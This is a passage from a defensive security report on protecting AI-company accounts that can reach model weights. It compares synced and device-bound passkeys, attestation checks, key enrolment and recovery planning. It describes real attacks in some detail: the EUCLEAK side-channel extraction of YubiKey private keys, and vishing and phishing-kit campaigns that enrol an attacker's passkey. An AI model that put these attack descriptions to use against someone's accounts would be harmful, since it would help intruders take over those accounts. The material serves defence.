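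If a phone with a synced key is stolen, the service can't cancel only that phone's copy, because all of the user's devices hold the same private key. It has to cancel the key everywhere and enrol a new one.

Sharing is harder to control. Büttner and Gruschka found that Apple's password manager and most third-party ones let users share passkeys with other people. They advise treating sharing as irreversible, because the recipient may have extracted the key before the original owner withdraws access in the app. A departing employee could keep a shared key, or an attacker could trick somebody into sharing one with the wrong account. NIST advises agencies dealing with the public to assume that users may share any synced key. An owner can also lend out a security key, but can't use it while somebody else has it.

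Secure elements can also fail. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security lab NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack that extracts private keys from Infineon chips, including the one in the popular YubiKey 5 series. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 security evaluations at the highest level.

The chips sign with an algorithm called ECDSA. For each signature the chip picks a fresh secret number k, derives a public value r from it, and computes

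s = k⁻¹ (h + r·d) mod n

where h is the hash of the message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. The signature is the pair (r, s). As long as k stays secret, so does d. But anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve for the private key:

d = r⁻¹ (s·k − h) mod n

The time Infineon's software took to invert the signing nonce k varied with the numbers involved. Roche measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it signed, worked out k from the timing and then calculated the private key d. An attacker who has d can clone the security key.

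The attacker needs the device in hand for a few minutes to take measurements. SC Media reports that the attack also requires about $11,000 of equipment and advanced engineering skills. Those skills aren't extremely rare, though. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a team at the security company NCC Group reproduced the attack in two weeks with equipment it had partly built itself.

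Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rates the flaw as moderate. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, replaced the Infineon software in firmware 5.7 and began shipping keys with it in May 2024. The company blocks all firmware updates, saying they could introduce new vulnerabilities, so owners of older keys have to buy new keys, enrol them and remove the old ones to get the fix. Yubico didn't set up a replacement programme, but it advised owners to keep hold of their keys and deregister any they lose.

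That advice is reasonable for most people but less so for weight custodians, whose attackers may include intelligence services. Someone could take a security key from a hotel room and return it before the owner notices, so nobody would deregister it. The attacker might still need the owner's password or PIN. Yubico also warns that an attacker could extract the attestation key, which is used to verify a device's model, and use it to make a fake device appear to be a genuine YubiKey.

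Replacing security keys is cheap for a small group. Büttner and Gruschka put the price of a key at $30 to more than $100. At $30 to $100 each, two new keys for each of 50 people would cost $3,000 to $10,000. For 5,000 people, they would cost $300,000 to $1 million, plus the work of enrolling them.

Laptop chips can have the same problem, since NinjaLab lists all Infineon TPMs running the flawed software as vulnerable. Synced keys have an advantage here because a provider can often fix its software for everyone in a few days. But an attacker has to be holding a device to exploit EUCLEAK and can expose only one device at a time, while a flaw in a sync service can expose all of a person's keys to an attacker in another country. For the most sensitive accounts, the risk from EUCLEAK is easier to manage.

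### The case for synced keys

The best argument for syncing is that people lose devices, and a company that hasn't planned for this will improvise. In *Why Aren't We Using Passkeys?*, Lassak, Pan and colleagues (2024) interviewed 32 security chiefs, sign-in specialists and FIDO experts in 28 interviews between November 2022 and April 2023. Some described a fallback in which the company sends a one-time code to a colleague, who passes it on in person or by phone. Lassak and colleagues warn that an attacker could get through this process by deception, and that employees may be ashamed to admit a loss to their superiors. An employee whose new phone can download the old key doesn't need this process.

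Strict rules can also push people towards less secure sign-in methods. NIST tells agencies not to reject synced keys on public websites merely because there is no proof of the device's model, since users would probably switch to methods open to phishing, such as codes sent by text message. Employees have less choice, but they also look for ways around a sign-in that keeps failing.

The interviews contain several accounts of what security keys cost a company:

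- At one organisation, uptake never rose above 65% even after a year. The interviewee blamed mistrust of the employer and technical faults that had locked some staff out during the launch.
- Another found enrolment so complicated that its IT department had to help many employees through it.
- Large international companies had trouble physically getting keys to their staff.
- Old software, such as programs that control industrial machines, often didn't support the new sign-in at all.

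Nobody in the study estimated the total cost of these problems, but some interviewees called cost one of the main obstacles, even after they had deployed the keys. Participants rated the lack of a standard fallback among the three worst obstacles.

Ten interviewees favoured synced keys and eight were critical. Several supporters said syncing solved account recovery, which they considered the biggest weakness of FIDO sign-in. One critic expected synced keys to be useful only for "low-value accounts". An expert who worked on the standards accepted that syncing wasn't the first choice for security but saw no other adequate way to move keys between devices.

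The study was small, covered mostly German and US organisations, and was done when synced keys were new. Experience since then has been somewhat better. *From TOTPs to Security Keys* (Lassak, Lindemann and Kowalewski, 2025) compared security keys with passwords and one-time codes in a five-week trial at a mid-sized IT company. The 34 employees were significantly more satisfied with the keys, and fingerprint models saved nearly five seconds per sign-in, although some hardware didn't work together. *The State of Passkey Deployment in the Enterprise* (2025) found that most of the companies surveyed had introduced passkeys or were doing so, with a mix of device-bound and synced ones. The survey comes from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys.

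Some of the usual objections to device-bound keys matter less inside an AI company. *QES-Backed Virtual FIDO2 Authenticators* (2026) cites the burden of registering each device with every service and repeating this after a loss. With single sign-on, staff register a key once, with the identity provider. One expert interviewed by Lassak and colleagues called a second security key a trivial and effective answer to loss. Another thought it too inconvenient for consumers but possibly acceptable in a company.

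Companies can make syncing safer than it is for consumers. NIST considers device management an effective way to stop employees from moving keys to unapproved devices or sync services, and it also recommends restricting recovery through managed accounts. An engineer who breaks a laptop then gets the key back on its replacement, but can't copy it to a personal phone or send it to a friend. The company still depends on the provider, and *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) notes that this dependence can conflict with security policies or regulations. The company also has to confirm that its provider offers these controls, as Retool learned with its authenticator app.

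These points make a good case for synced keys on ordinary accounts, because a large workforce will lose many devices and managed syncing is far safer than passwords with one-time codes. The case is much weaker for a few dozen people with access to model weights. Their company can afford spare keys and personal help with enrolment, and their attackers have more reason to attack the sync service.

### A rule for choosing

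Accounts that can read model weights, release a model or loosen a safeguard need device-bound keys, and so do accounts that can reset the sign-in for any of them. The company shouldn't use a credential for these accounts if someone who has never touched the owner's hardware could get a working copy, even if a second person has to approve the action. A separate security key that requires a PIN and a touch is the preferred place to keep a device-bound key. The laptop's chip is acceptable if it requires a PIN or fingerprint for every sign-in, but a key kept there is still exposed to any malware on the laptop.

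For other accounts, a synced key is a sensible default if the company manages the sync account, has switched off sharing and export, and nobody can add a device or restore the keys using only information that a caller could persuade an employee to reveal. If a provider can't meet these conditions, the company should choose another provider or use device-bound keys for these accounts too.

Stored passwords are a last resort for old systems that support nothing better. If such a system also uses one-time codes, the seeds that generate them should stay on one device and out of any account that syncs the password. Otherwise, someone who breaks into that account gets both.

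A device-bound key is worth the extra trouble only if an attacker would also find it hard to get a replacement. If the help desk issues replacements too easily, a synced key with strict, company-managed recovery gives better protection. A company with this problem can reasonably keep ordinary staff on synced keys for now, and should fix the replacement process first for the people who can access the model weights.

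## Enrolling a key and checking that it is device-bound

An attacker who adds their own public key to an engineer's account can sign in as easily as the engineer, and secure hardware will protect the attacker's private key just as well. The protection therefore depends on how the company enrols keys and whether the service can verify what kind of device made them.

### Issuing the first key

An employee who already has a key can sign in with it to add another. A new employee has nothing to sign in with, so the company needs some other way to tie the first key to the right person. For a high-risk account, a careful procedure looks like this:

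1. A member of the security staff checks the person's identity documents, preferably face to face, against the hiring or vetting record.
2. The staff member hands over two security keys and a one-time pass, which is a temporary code that opens the account just long enough to register a key. They also record the keys' serial numbers.
3. The new employee signs in with the pass on a company-managed laptop, sets a PIN on the first key and registers it.
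4. The employee signs out, signs in again with the first key and registers the second.
5. An administrator deletes the pass and checks that the account lists those two keys and no other way in.

In step 4, the employee signs in again to confirm that the first key works before anyone relies on it, as NIST recommends. When the employee registers the second key, the service should send the browser a list of the keys already on the account. Under W3C's standard, a device that holds one of those keys will not create another. Without the list, the employee could register the same device twice and believe they had a spare.

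Microsoft's Entra ID has a pass of this kind. By default, the pass lasts an hour and can be used any number of times in that hour, according to *Configure Temporary Access Pass to register passwordless authentication methods*. Administrators can extend it to as long as 30 days. For high-risk accounts, they should instead limit it to one use. The employee then has 10 minutes after signing in to register a key. Any session started with the pass ends when the pass expires.

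A pass is still a code that an employee could read out to a caller. The company can avoid this risk by registering the key before the employee receives it. Microsoft offers administrators a preview feature for this, and W3C describes an employer that posts a preconfigured key and sends its temporary PIN separately. Okta, another identity provider, considers pre-registered physical keys the strongest starting point. A company with a few dozen weight custodians can hand over the keys in person, so nobody can intercept them in the post. The administrators who register the keys need the same protection as the accounts they serve.

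Vetted outside users are harder to enrol. Entra doesn't let guests register passkeys in the host company's directory. If guests sign in through their own employer, the AI company depends on that employer's enrolment procedure. The AI company could avoid that dependence by giving guests full accounts and issuing the keys itself.

### How a service recognises a device-bound key

Every new key comes with two flags. Backup Eligible (BE) shows whether the key can ever be copied off its device, and Backup State (BS) shows whether a backup currently exists.

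| BE | BS | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Device-bound |
| 1 | 0 | Can sync, but has no backup yet |
| 1 | 1 | Can sync, and has a backup |
| 0 | 1 | Not allowed; the service should reject it |

A company that wants device-bound keys should test BE, which never changes, because a key with no backup today may have one tomorrow.

The reply also contains a model identifier, a 128-bit number that all devices of the same make and model share. The service can compare this identifier with the company's list of accepted models.

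The authenticator sets the flags and the identifier itself, so a program that imitates one can send any values. W3C's standard includes a test command that changes the backup eligibility of a simulated authenticator. Microsoft warns in its instructions for Entra that, without attestation, Entra can't guarantee anything about a passkey, including whether it is synced, and lists of model identifiers are only a guide.

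Attestation adds evidence that is much harder to fake. The maker puts a separate private key, the attestation key, into each device. In the common "packed" format, the device uses it at registration to compute

attestation signature = Sign(attestation private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

At registration, the authenticator data contain the flags, the model identifier and the new public key. If anyone changes one of them afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

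The service still has to establish that the attestation key belongs to a real manufacturer, which it does through a chain of certificates, each used to verify the next. W3C recommends three tiers: the maker's root certificate, an issuing certificate for each product line, and the certificate for the attestation key. The service can find the certificates to trust in the FIDO Alliance's public list of registered models, which the Alliance signs and suggests downloading once a month. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Metadata Statement* (2025) describes how the service looks up the model's entry and verifies that the attestation certificate is in that entry or chains to one that is.

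Suppose a company accepts one model of security key for weight access and requires a PIN. An engineer registers a genuine key of that model. An attacker who has phished a session on another account tries to register a key from a program that imitates the same model.

| Check | Genuine security key | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, origin and domain | Match | Match, because the attacker's browser is on the real site |
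| Flags, as one byte | 01000101 | 01000101, copied |
| Model identifier | On the company's list | On the list, copied |
| Attestation signature | Valid, from the maker's attestation key | Valid, but from the new key itself |
| Certificate chain | Leads to the maker's certificate in the FIDO list | None |
| Result | Accept | Reject |

From right to left, the first 1 in the flags records a touch, the second records a PIN or fingerprint check, and the third shows that data about a new key is present. BE and BS are the fourth and fifth digits from the right, and both are 0 here. If its flags were accurate, a synced key with a backup would send 01011101 and fail the second check.

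The imitation passes the first three checks, so a service that looked only at the flags and the model identifier would have stored the attacker's key. The imitation's signature is also mathematically valid, because WebAuthn allows "self attestation", in which the new key signs for itself, but this provides no evidence about the device. W3C allows a service to store such a key and treat it as unproven, so the company has to set its policy to reject it.

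Attestation identifies the model of a security key but not its owner, so an attacker can buy a genuine key of the right model and pass every check in the table. W3C warns that an attestation statement can't show that the key came from the device the user intended. WebAuthn also allows a form of attestation that identifies the individual device. If the company's keys support it, the service can check each new key against the serial numbers from step 2. Otherwise the company has to control who can enrol a key.

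### What attestation costs

Services could use attestation certificates to track people or link their accounts. Manufacturers reduce this risk by giving many devices of one model the same attestation key, so the certificate identifies only the model. Staff lose little privacy because their employer issued the key and already knows who has it. A vetted outside user who also uses the key for private accounts has more reason to object to attestation, particularly if the company wants to identify the individual device.

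Attestation also restricts the choice of device. Synced passkeys, which people find easiest to set up, don't support it. According to *Enable synced passkeys in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), 99% of users of Microsoft's consumer accounts register them successfully, and signing in takes 3 seconds, compared with 69 for a password and a traditional second factor. Administrators also can't enforce attestation for device-bound passkeys stored on a Windows computer, according to *Enable Microsoft Entra passkey on Windows (preview)* (2026). A company on Entra that requires attestation for weight access will therefore need security keys, or passkeys in Microsoft's phone app, even if its laptops have suitable chips.

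NIST recommends attestation for federal staff and contractors. In Microsoft's example policy, administrators, executives and engineers must use device-bound keys with attestation, while sales and human resources staff may use synced keys without it.

Two details of Entra could undermine such a policy. Entra checks attestation only at registration, so keys that staff enrolled before the company required it keep working, and the company would have to find and replace them. Entra also accepts a key that satisfies the rules for any one of a user's groups, so an engineer who also belongs to an all-staff group with looser rules could register a synced key.

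### NIST's rule for adding a key

Before somebody adds an authenticator to an account, NIST requires them to sign in at this level:

required level = min(highest level the account supports now, highest level at which the new authenticator will be used)

An engineer whose account already supports AAL3 must sign in at AAL3 to add another AAL3 key. If the account supports only AAL2, signing in at AAL2 is enough to add an AAL3 key, because the engineer can't yet sign in at a higher level.

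This second case is a weakness for high-risk accounts. An attacker who phishes a password and a one-time code, which are enough for AAL2, could add a security key to the account and then pass an AAL3 check. A company can be exposed to this attack even if it follows NIST's rule, so it should treat an employee's first AAL3 key as a first issue, with the full identity check, even if the employee has worked there for years.

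NIST also requires the service to notify the user through a mechanism independent of the one used to add the key. A message in the same browser window wouldn't count, and would be useless if an attacker controlled that window. The service must support at least two notification addresses per account, although users may register only one, and the notice must include a contact for users who didn't add the key. The service must record the date and time of each addition, and should record its source, such as the IP address.

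If the new key is on a different device from the one where the user has signed in, the user can carry a code from one device to the other. NIST requires the code to work only once and expire within 10 minutes, and bans sending it by email. It warns that an attacker could trick a user into entering or revealing the code, and considers a QR code from a trusted page safer because it typically also contains the service's web address.

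### Attacks on enrolment in 2026

Now that companies are introducing passkeys, attackers have a believable reason to phone employees. Since May 2026, Microsoft's business customers have been able to prompt staff to register a passkey when they sign in. Microsoft (2026) then announced that passkeys would become the default in Entra from 1 September, with prompts for people who had been using text messages or voice calls. An employee who has seen these prompts may not be surprised by a call about passkey setup. Okta found that one in five of the warnings it sent to customers over a month in mid-2026 concerned phishing domains containing the word "passkey".

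*Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) describes a group that Okta tracks as O-UNC-066. Since April, its callers have directed employees to copies of their company's Microsoft sign-in page. Okta analysed the code behind these pages and found that an operator chooses which page the victim sees next, so the operator can request the password and then whichever second factor the real site requires. The final pages simulate creating a passkey, tell the victim to write down a "recovery key" made of ordinary words, and report success. Bordjiba knows of no such word list in Microsoft's real process.

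Researchers have mostly inferred what the attackers do meanwhile. Bordjiba assumes that an operator enters the stolen details on Microsoft's real site within seconds. He thinks the fake pages probably keep the victim busy while the attacker enrols their own passkey. Okta hadn't directly observed any compromised Microsoft accounts, although in its separate advice on enrolment it states as fact that the attacker enrols a passkey. The evidence for the thefts that follow is better. Help Net Security's *Extortion crew hijacks Microsoft 365 accounts via fake passkey setup* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks documented the same campaign in June. The company's researchers found that the attackers copied files from the victims' cloud storage and sent extortion messages from the victims' accounts.

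Microsoft can see more of what happens inside the accounts. In September, Microsoft (2026) reported intrusions since May in which callers told a similar story but often weren't trying to enrol a passkey. Some relayed the victim's sign-in through a fake page. Others persuaded the victim to visit Microsoft's real site and enter a code that authorised the attacker's program. The attackers then typically added a phone number, an authenticator app or a software code generator to the account. In a log that Microsoft published, a code generator appeared about three minutes after the victim's own app was last used. In another case, the attackers signed in with an app already on the account, so Microsoft inferred that they had added it days earlier.

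Biometric Update's *Fake passkey setup requests lead to Microsoft 365 account compromises* notes that Microsoft reported no stolen passkeys. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, since Microsoft attributes the intrusions to several groups with different habits. A company should watch for every kind of new sign-in method, because an alert for passkeys alone would have missed the additions Microsoft describes.

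A phishing kit called iAuthFlow v2 automates the enrolment of an attacker's passkey. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes mainly from the seller. Abnormal AI's *iAuthFlow v2 Enrolls Google Passkeys That Survive Password Resets* (2026) draws on forum posts, demonstration videos and a test copy of the site. Abnormal AI, which sells email security, didn't run the attack. The kit costs $10,000 before extra modules. The version Abnormal AI examined targets Google accounts, and the seller advertises others for Microsoft, iCloud and LinkedIn.

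In the recorded demonstration, the victim signs in through a fake page that relays everything to a browser on the attacker's server. The test account already has a passkey, but the victim chooses a one-time code, which the kit can relay. The kit's log shows a new passkey on the account six seconds after the sign-in. The victim later changes the password, which ends the attacker's session, but the attacker gets back in with the new passkey.

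Abnormal AI suggests that the kit may keep its passkey in a simulated authenticator like those browser developers use for testing. This is a guess, but if it is right, a service that required attestation would have rejected the key.

### Why the attacker's key survives a password change

The service stores passwords and public keys as separate entries. Changing the password and ending open sessions invalidates the old password and the session tokens, but the attacker's public key stays on the account until someone deletes it. The attacker still has the private key, and because a passkey that requires a PIN or fingerprint can count as two factors, they may be able to sign in without the new password.

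An extra authenticator app also stays on the account, but it normally supplies only the second factor. Microsoft says that such a method doesn't by itself preserve an attacker's access after a complete reset of credentials and sessions. The app becomes useful to the attacker again if they steal the new password or if the company missed a session during the reset.

After an account takeover, the company should end all sessions first, so that the attacker can't add another key during the clean-up. It can then compare the keys on the account with the serial numbers it recorded at issue and delete any key it doesn't recognise before letting the owner back in. NIST considers it usually worse to leave a compromised key active than to remove a good one by mistake. An owner with two keys can probably still sign in after such a mistake.

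### Which countermeasure blocks which step

| Attacker's step | Countermeasure | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a phished session to add a key | Require a new sign-in with an existing device-bound key | Can't protect the first key |
| Adds the key from their own computer | Accept new keys only from company-managed devices | Malware on a managed laptop |
| Enrols a key that exists only in software | Require attestation | Attacker can buy a genuine security key |
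| Keeps the new key without anyone noticing | Alert the owner and the security team | Owner may think the alert is about their own key |
| Uses the new key to reach sensitive systems | Impose a waiting period | Also delays the real owner |

The first countermeasure is the most effective, because a fake page can't obtain a usable signature from the existing key. It has to apply to every key addition and to help-desk resets, and it fails if older sign-in methods can still authorise a new key. Entra's basic rule requires only a multi-factor sign-in within the previous five minutes, and an attacker who has just relayed a one-time code satisfies it. At the speed of the iAuthFlow demonstration, the attacker would have almost all of the five minutes left. Microsoft recommends requiring a new phishing-resistant sign-in each time and blocking additions when the sign-in looks risky. Okta gives similar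 advice on phishing-resistant sign-in.

The device requirement would stop the iAuthFlow attack at a different point, because the browser that adds the passkey runs on the attacker's server. Microsoft's advice allows a known network location instead of a managed device. For high-risk accounts, the company should require the managed device, because an attacker may already have access to the office network.

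An alert to the account owner may not expose an attacker's passkey. Microsoft emails the owner when someone adds a passkey to their account, but Bordjiba points out that a victim of O-UNC-066 has just seen a page announcing a successful registration, and that the attacker can give the new key a harmless name. The victim is then likely to mistake the warning for a confirmation. The security team should therefore receive every alert for a high-risk account and check it against the list of keys the company has issued. If the key isn't on the list, the team can suspend it and phone the owner on a number already on file.

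A waiting period gives them time to do this. Google may hold a new passkey for up to seven days before it works for sign-in, and may ask for an older passkey or a security key to shorten the wait, according to Biometric Update's *Google passkey attack exposes credential enrollment weak spot*. Abnormal AI doesn't report how long the iAuthFlow seller waited before using the new passkey, so the demonstration is poor evidence about whether such a delay works.

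An AI company could let a new key open email at once but delay its access to model weights, releases and safeguard settings for a day or more. The company could waive the delay if the owner confirmed the new key with an older one, or if two members of the security staff had issued it in person. Engineers who registered two keys on their first day would then rarely have to wait, because after losing one they could use the other to approve its replacement.

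## Planning recovery with spare keys, recovery codes and emergency accounts

Some engineers will lose both security keys, and the company must then either refuse them access or accept some other proof of identity. Rough arithmetic shows how much risk a recovery route adds and how often anyone would need it.

### What recovery adds to the risk of takeover

Suppose that any one of several routes is enough to get into an account. If an attacker has a chance pᵢ of getting through route i in a year, and the routes are independent, then

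P(takeover) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

If the yearly risk is 0.1% for the security key and 2% for recovery, the total is 1 − 0.999 × 0.98, or 2.10%. These numbers are illustrative, but a gap like this is plausible if the key is protected hardware and recovery needs only a phone call.

| Change | Yearly risk of takeover |
|---|---|
| None | 2.10% |
| Halve the key's risk | 2.05% |
| Halve the recovery risk | 1.10% |
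| Require two recovery proofs, each with a 2% risk | 0.14% |
| Replace recovery with a second security key | 0.20% |

A better key hardly changes the total risk, because the risk from recovery is 2% and the risk from the key is only 0.1%. Even if the two risks aren't independent, the total is between 2% and their sum, 2.1%.

Independence matters much more when recovery requires two proofs. The 0.14% figure is correct only if obtaining one proof brings an attacker no closer to obtaining the other. But an engineer who reads out a saved code to a convincing caller will probably read out a texted code as well. If an attacker who obtains the first proof always obtains the second, the total is 2.10% again.

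In *Account Recovery (v3)*, a guide for designers of sign-in systems, Saxe (2021) concludes that recovery must be at least as secure as the usual sign-in. Saxe's family owned shares through a website whose password Saxe could never remember. Every year Saxe got in through the recovery page by giving a mother-in-law's maiden name and a wife's date of birth. The site didn't require a new password or notify the account holder, so recovery had in effect become the normal way to sign in.

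### How often people lose both keys

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, each key has a 3% chance of being lost in a year, and nobody replaces lost keys until the year ends. If everyone has one key, about 30 people lose access each year. If everyone has two and the losses are independent, the expected number is 1,000 × 0.03², or 0.9.

But a stolen bag may contain both keys. If there is also a 0.5% chance a year of losing both together, the number of lockouts becomes

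1,000 × (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.03²) ≈ 5.9

Five of those 5.9 lockouts come from losing both keys at once, so a third key on the same key ring would do little good. Storing the spare elsewhere helps much more. In the table, this cuts the assumed chance of losing both keys together to 0.05%.

| Lockouts a year among 1,000 staff | Keys often together | Keys stored separately |
|---|---|---|
| Lost keys replaced at the end of the year | 5.9 | 1.4 |
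| Lost keys replaced within a week | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Replacing a lost key within a week works because staff are then locked out only if they lose the second key in that same week. Staff lose about 60 of their 2,000 keys a year, and the chance of losing the other key within a week is 0.03/52, or about 0.06%. Separate losses would therefore cause about 0.03 lockouts a year. Prompt replacement doesn't help when someone loses both keys at once, so the company needs both measures.

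At these rates, a group of 50 people with access to model weights would have one lockout every three or four years if they often kept their keys together and replaced them late, and about one in 37 years if they did neither. Because lockouts would be so rare, a company can use a slow, strict recovery process. It should replace the 3% with the rate of lost keys in its own records, but it should probably distrust the figure for joint losses, since a small company may see none for years.

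### Spare keys

The idea that a second key is the best form of recovery predates synced passkeys. Kunke, Wiefling and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Account Recovery Strategies with FIDO2-based Passwordless Authentication*, rated 12 recovery methods on 23 criteria for usability, ease of deployment and security. A backup security key did best. Security questions did significantly worse than passwords, and Kunke and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which 12% of such questions could be answered at the first attempt with the help of social networks. Most methods in use did worse than methods that had only been proposed.

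Kunke and colleagues assessed the methods on paper, without testing any of them on users, and limited their results to accounts that need only one factor. Their main complaint about the backup key was that the user had to register it separately with every service and, after losing a key, remove the lost one from every service too.

A proposed scheme called pre-emptive syncing is intended to fix this. The user would pair the main key and the backup once, and the backup would generate a large stock of key pairs in advance. If the main key were lost, the backup would sign statements delegating its rights to a new key, and services could verify those statements. No private key would leave its device.

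The industry instead copied the private keys themselves. Kunke and colleagues had also rated a method of this kind, which they called key copy. For most consumers, syncing has made losing a phone much less serious. The 2023 revision of Saxe's guide recommends synced passkeys as one way to reduce the risk of losing access, but warns that companies have to assess each provider's recovery process separately. Büttner and Gruschka observed in 2025 that services hadn't widely adopted the proposals for recovering device-bound keys. The answer from 2021 therefore still applies to accounts that need such keys, and single sign-on has removed most of the inconvenience.

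A spare key can fail without anyone noticing. Its owner may forget the PIN, or an administrator may delete it from the account during a clean-up. Temoshok and colleagues require a key to disable itself after at most 10 consecutive wrong PINs, so an engineer who guesses at the PIN could lose the only way back into the account. A thief could also take a spare from a drawer months before its owner looks for it.

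A company can store each spare key in a numbered, tamper-evident bag in a safe at another site. About every three months, the owner should open the bag, sign in with the key and seal it in a new bag. The company should also send an alert whenever someone uses a spare outside these tests.

### Recovery codes and recovery contacts

Under NIST's rules, a recovery code that the user saves in advance must contain at least 64 random bits, which fit into 13 letters and digits. Because 64 bits allow about 1.8 × 10^19 values and the service limits the number of guesses, an attacker is very unlikely to guess the code. The service stores only a hash of the code and issues a new code after each use.

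A caller or a fake page can trick a user into giving up a recovery code, as with a one-time code. NIST intends users to keep the recovery code offline, for example on paper. If an engineer photographs the paper and the phone uploads the picture to a cloud account, the code becomes a recoverable secret, and whoever gets into that account may be able to bypass the hardware key. Saxe points to the related mistake of keeping recovery codes in the same password manager as the credentials they are supposed to replace. A user who loses access to the manager then loses both.

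The owner can test a saved code only by using it, which also replaces it. Testing it once a year is probably enough, provided that the owner finds the code where it should be and destroys the old copy.

Codes that a service sends at the time of recovery are weaker. They need only six digits, and their safety depends on where the service sends them. An attacker may already have access to the mailbox, or may persuade a mobile operator to move the victim's number to another SIM card. NIST limits how long these codes work:

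- 10 minutes by text message or voice call;
- 24 hours by email;
- 21 days by post within the contiguous United States, and 30 days elsewhere.

A recovery contact is a trusted person who receives the code and passes it on. NIST allows an extra 24 hours for this, and recommends reminding users every year to review their contacts. A contact who has left the company can't help, and a dishonest one can use the code. Saxe suggests having the contact only trigger the message containing the code, which goes directly to the account owner. This protects against a dishonest contact, but not against an attacker who controls the owner's phone or mailbox.

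A good test is for the security team to ask a contact, without warning, to help a colleague who hasn't lost anything, and to see whether the contact checks with that colleague before acting.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period gives the real owner time to notice a fraudulent recovery and cancel it, but it doesn't verify the requester's identity. If the owner cancels it with probability q, the risk from recovery falls from p to p(1 − q). With the 2% used above and an 80% chance of cancelling, the recovery risk falls to 0.4% and the total risk to about 0.50%.

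A waiting period before recovery depends on warnings that the attacker can't intercept. Saxe recommends sending them through every channel the user has agreed to, and to both the old and new addresses when an address changes. Temoshok and colleagues require a notice of every recovery. For an AAL3 account, the service must also send one to any postal address on file. A letter is hard for a remote attacker to intercept, but it will usually arrive after a 24-hour wait has ended, so it is better for discovering a takeover than for preventing one.

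The company should set the length of the wait by testing. The security team can start recoveries without warning, including on a Friday evening or while the owner is on a flight, and record how long somebody takes to cancel them. If a tenth of owners take more than two days, a 48-hour delay like the one in OpenAI's rules for its most capable cyber models would fail to stop about a tenth of attacks. For staff accounts, the company can also require its security team to approve each recovery, so that a recovery doesn't go through just because the owner hasn't responded.

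A waiting period on account recovery delays the real owner as well as an attacker. A researcher who wants to read model weights can tolerate the wait, but an operator who needs to stop a model cannot, so operators need a separate emergency account.

### Splitting a secret among several people

A company can split a secret that no single person should hold, such as the key to an encrypted backup, into n shares so that any k of them are enough to rebuild it. To make a 2-of-3 split with Adi Shamir's 1979 method, the company draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret, and gives each holder a different point on the line. Any two holders can use their points to find the line and therefore the secret, but one holder alone learns nothing about it, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any value.

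In a toy version, every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. The secret is 7 and the random slope is 3, so the line is y = 7 + 3x. The holders receive the points (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5). The first two holders subtract 10 from 2 to get a slope of −8, which is 3 modulo 11, then subtract that slope from 10 to recover the secret, 7. Real systems use enormous numbers, and a 3-of-5 split replaces the line with a curve that takes three points to determine.

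Adding shares helps protect against both theft and loss if the threshold is sensible. The table uses a 5% chance that a thief gets any one share and a 10% chance that its holder loses it, again treating these events as independent.

| Shares needed | Thief gets enough shares | Too few shares remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 27% |

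The 3-of-5 split protects better than 2-of-3 against both theft and loss, but it requires finding two more reliable people. The 3-of-3 split is very strong against theft but handles loss very badly.

In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members are professional cryptographers, could not decrypt its election results because a trustee had lost a share of the key. It had given three trustees one share each and required all three, so that no two could collude. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the announcement, which calls the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The association had to abandon the result. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that it decided to repeat the vote with a 2-of-3 rule, which lets any two trustees decrypt the votes, as the original design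 was meant to prevent. A 3-of-5 split would have tolerated two lost shares and still prevented two trustees from decrypting the votes on their own.

The percentages hold only if each share is lost or compromised independently of the others. One fire could destroy five shares kept in the same building, and one fraudulent caller could deceive five holders from the same team. To test the arrangement, the holders should meet at least once a year and rebuild a harmless secret that the company split in the same way. They should also confirm that they can still read their shares of the real secret. Rebuilding the real secret for practice would put all of it on one computer, where malware could copy it.

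Splitting can't restore a device-bound key, but several people can jointly approve a new key for the same account. Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State (2026) make the same distinction between restoring a secret and restoring control in *Cryptographic Key Recovery for Cryptoasset Custody and Financial Technologies*. They reviewed 77 recovery systems, mostly for cryptocurrency, where losing a key can mean losing the money. They found that recovery moves trust to other people and systems without removing the need for it, and that making recovery more available also creates ways to abuse it. Many of the designs don't adequately specify what should happen after a recovery. Only three of the 77 papers included a user study, so there is little evidence about users.

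For ordinary account recovery, joint approval is better than a split secret. Each approver can sign in with their own device-bound key, the identity provider records who approved what, and nobody has to assemble a secret. Saxe recommends such quorums for high-assurance accounts because a deceived or dishonest approver can't act alone. A split secret is more useful when the approval system itself may be down. In either case, the company should restrict access to the list of approvers or share holders, because an attacker could use it to choose targets.

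### NIST's recovery rules

NIST bases its minimum requirements for account recovery on the highest sign-in level the account supports and on how carefully the service checked the person's identity when it opened the account. NIST grades that identity check by identity assurance level (IAL), from IAL1 to IAL3. IAL3 requires an on-site session with a trained staff member, who also collects a biometric sample such as a fingerprint or facial image.

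| Account | What the user must provide |
|---|---|
| No identity check | A saved code, a code sent to an address on file, or a code from a recovery contact |
| Up to AAL2 | Two codes obtained by different methods; or one code plus sign-in with a remaining single-factor authenticator; or a repeat of the identity check, if there was one |
| AAL3, identity checked at IAL1 or IAL2 | The same as for AAL2 |
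| AAL3, identity checked at IAL3 | A biometric match with the sample from the original on-site session |

The third row matters most for AI companies. An engineer who must use phishing-resistant hardware every day could regain the account with a saved code and a texted code, both of which can be phished. An attacker who obtained both codes over the phone could register a new key. A company can therefore comply with AAL3 and still have a recovery route that removes much of the protection AAL3 provides.

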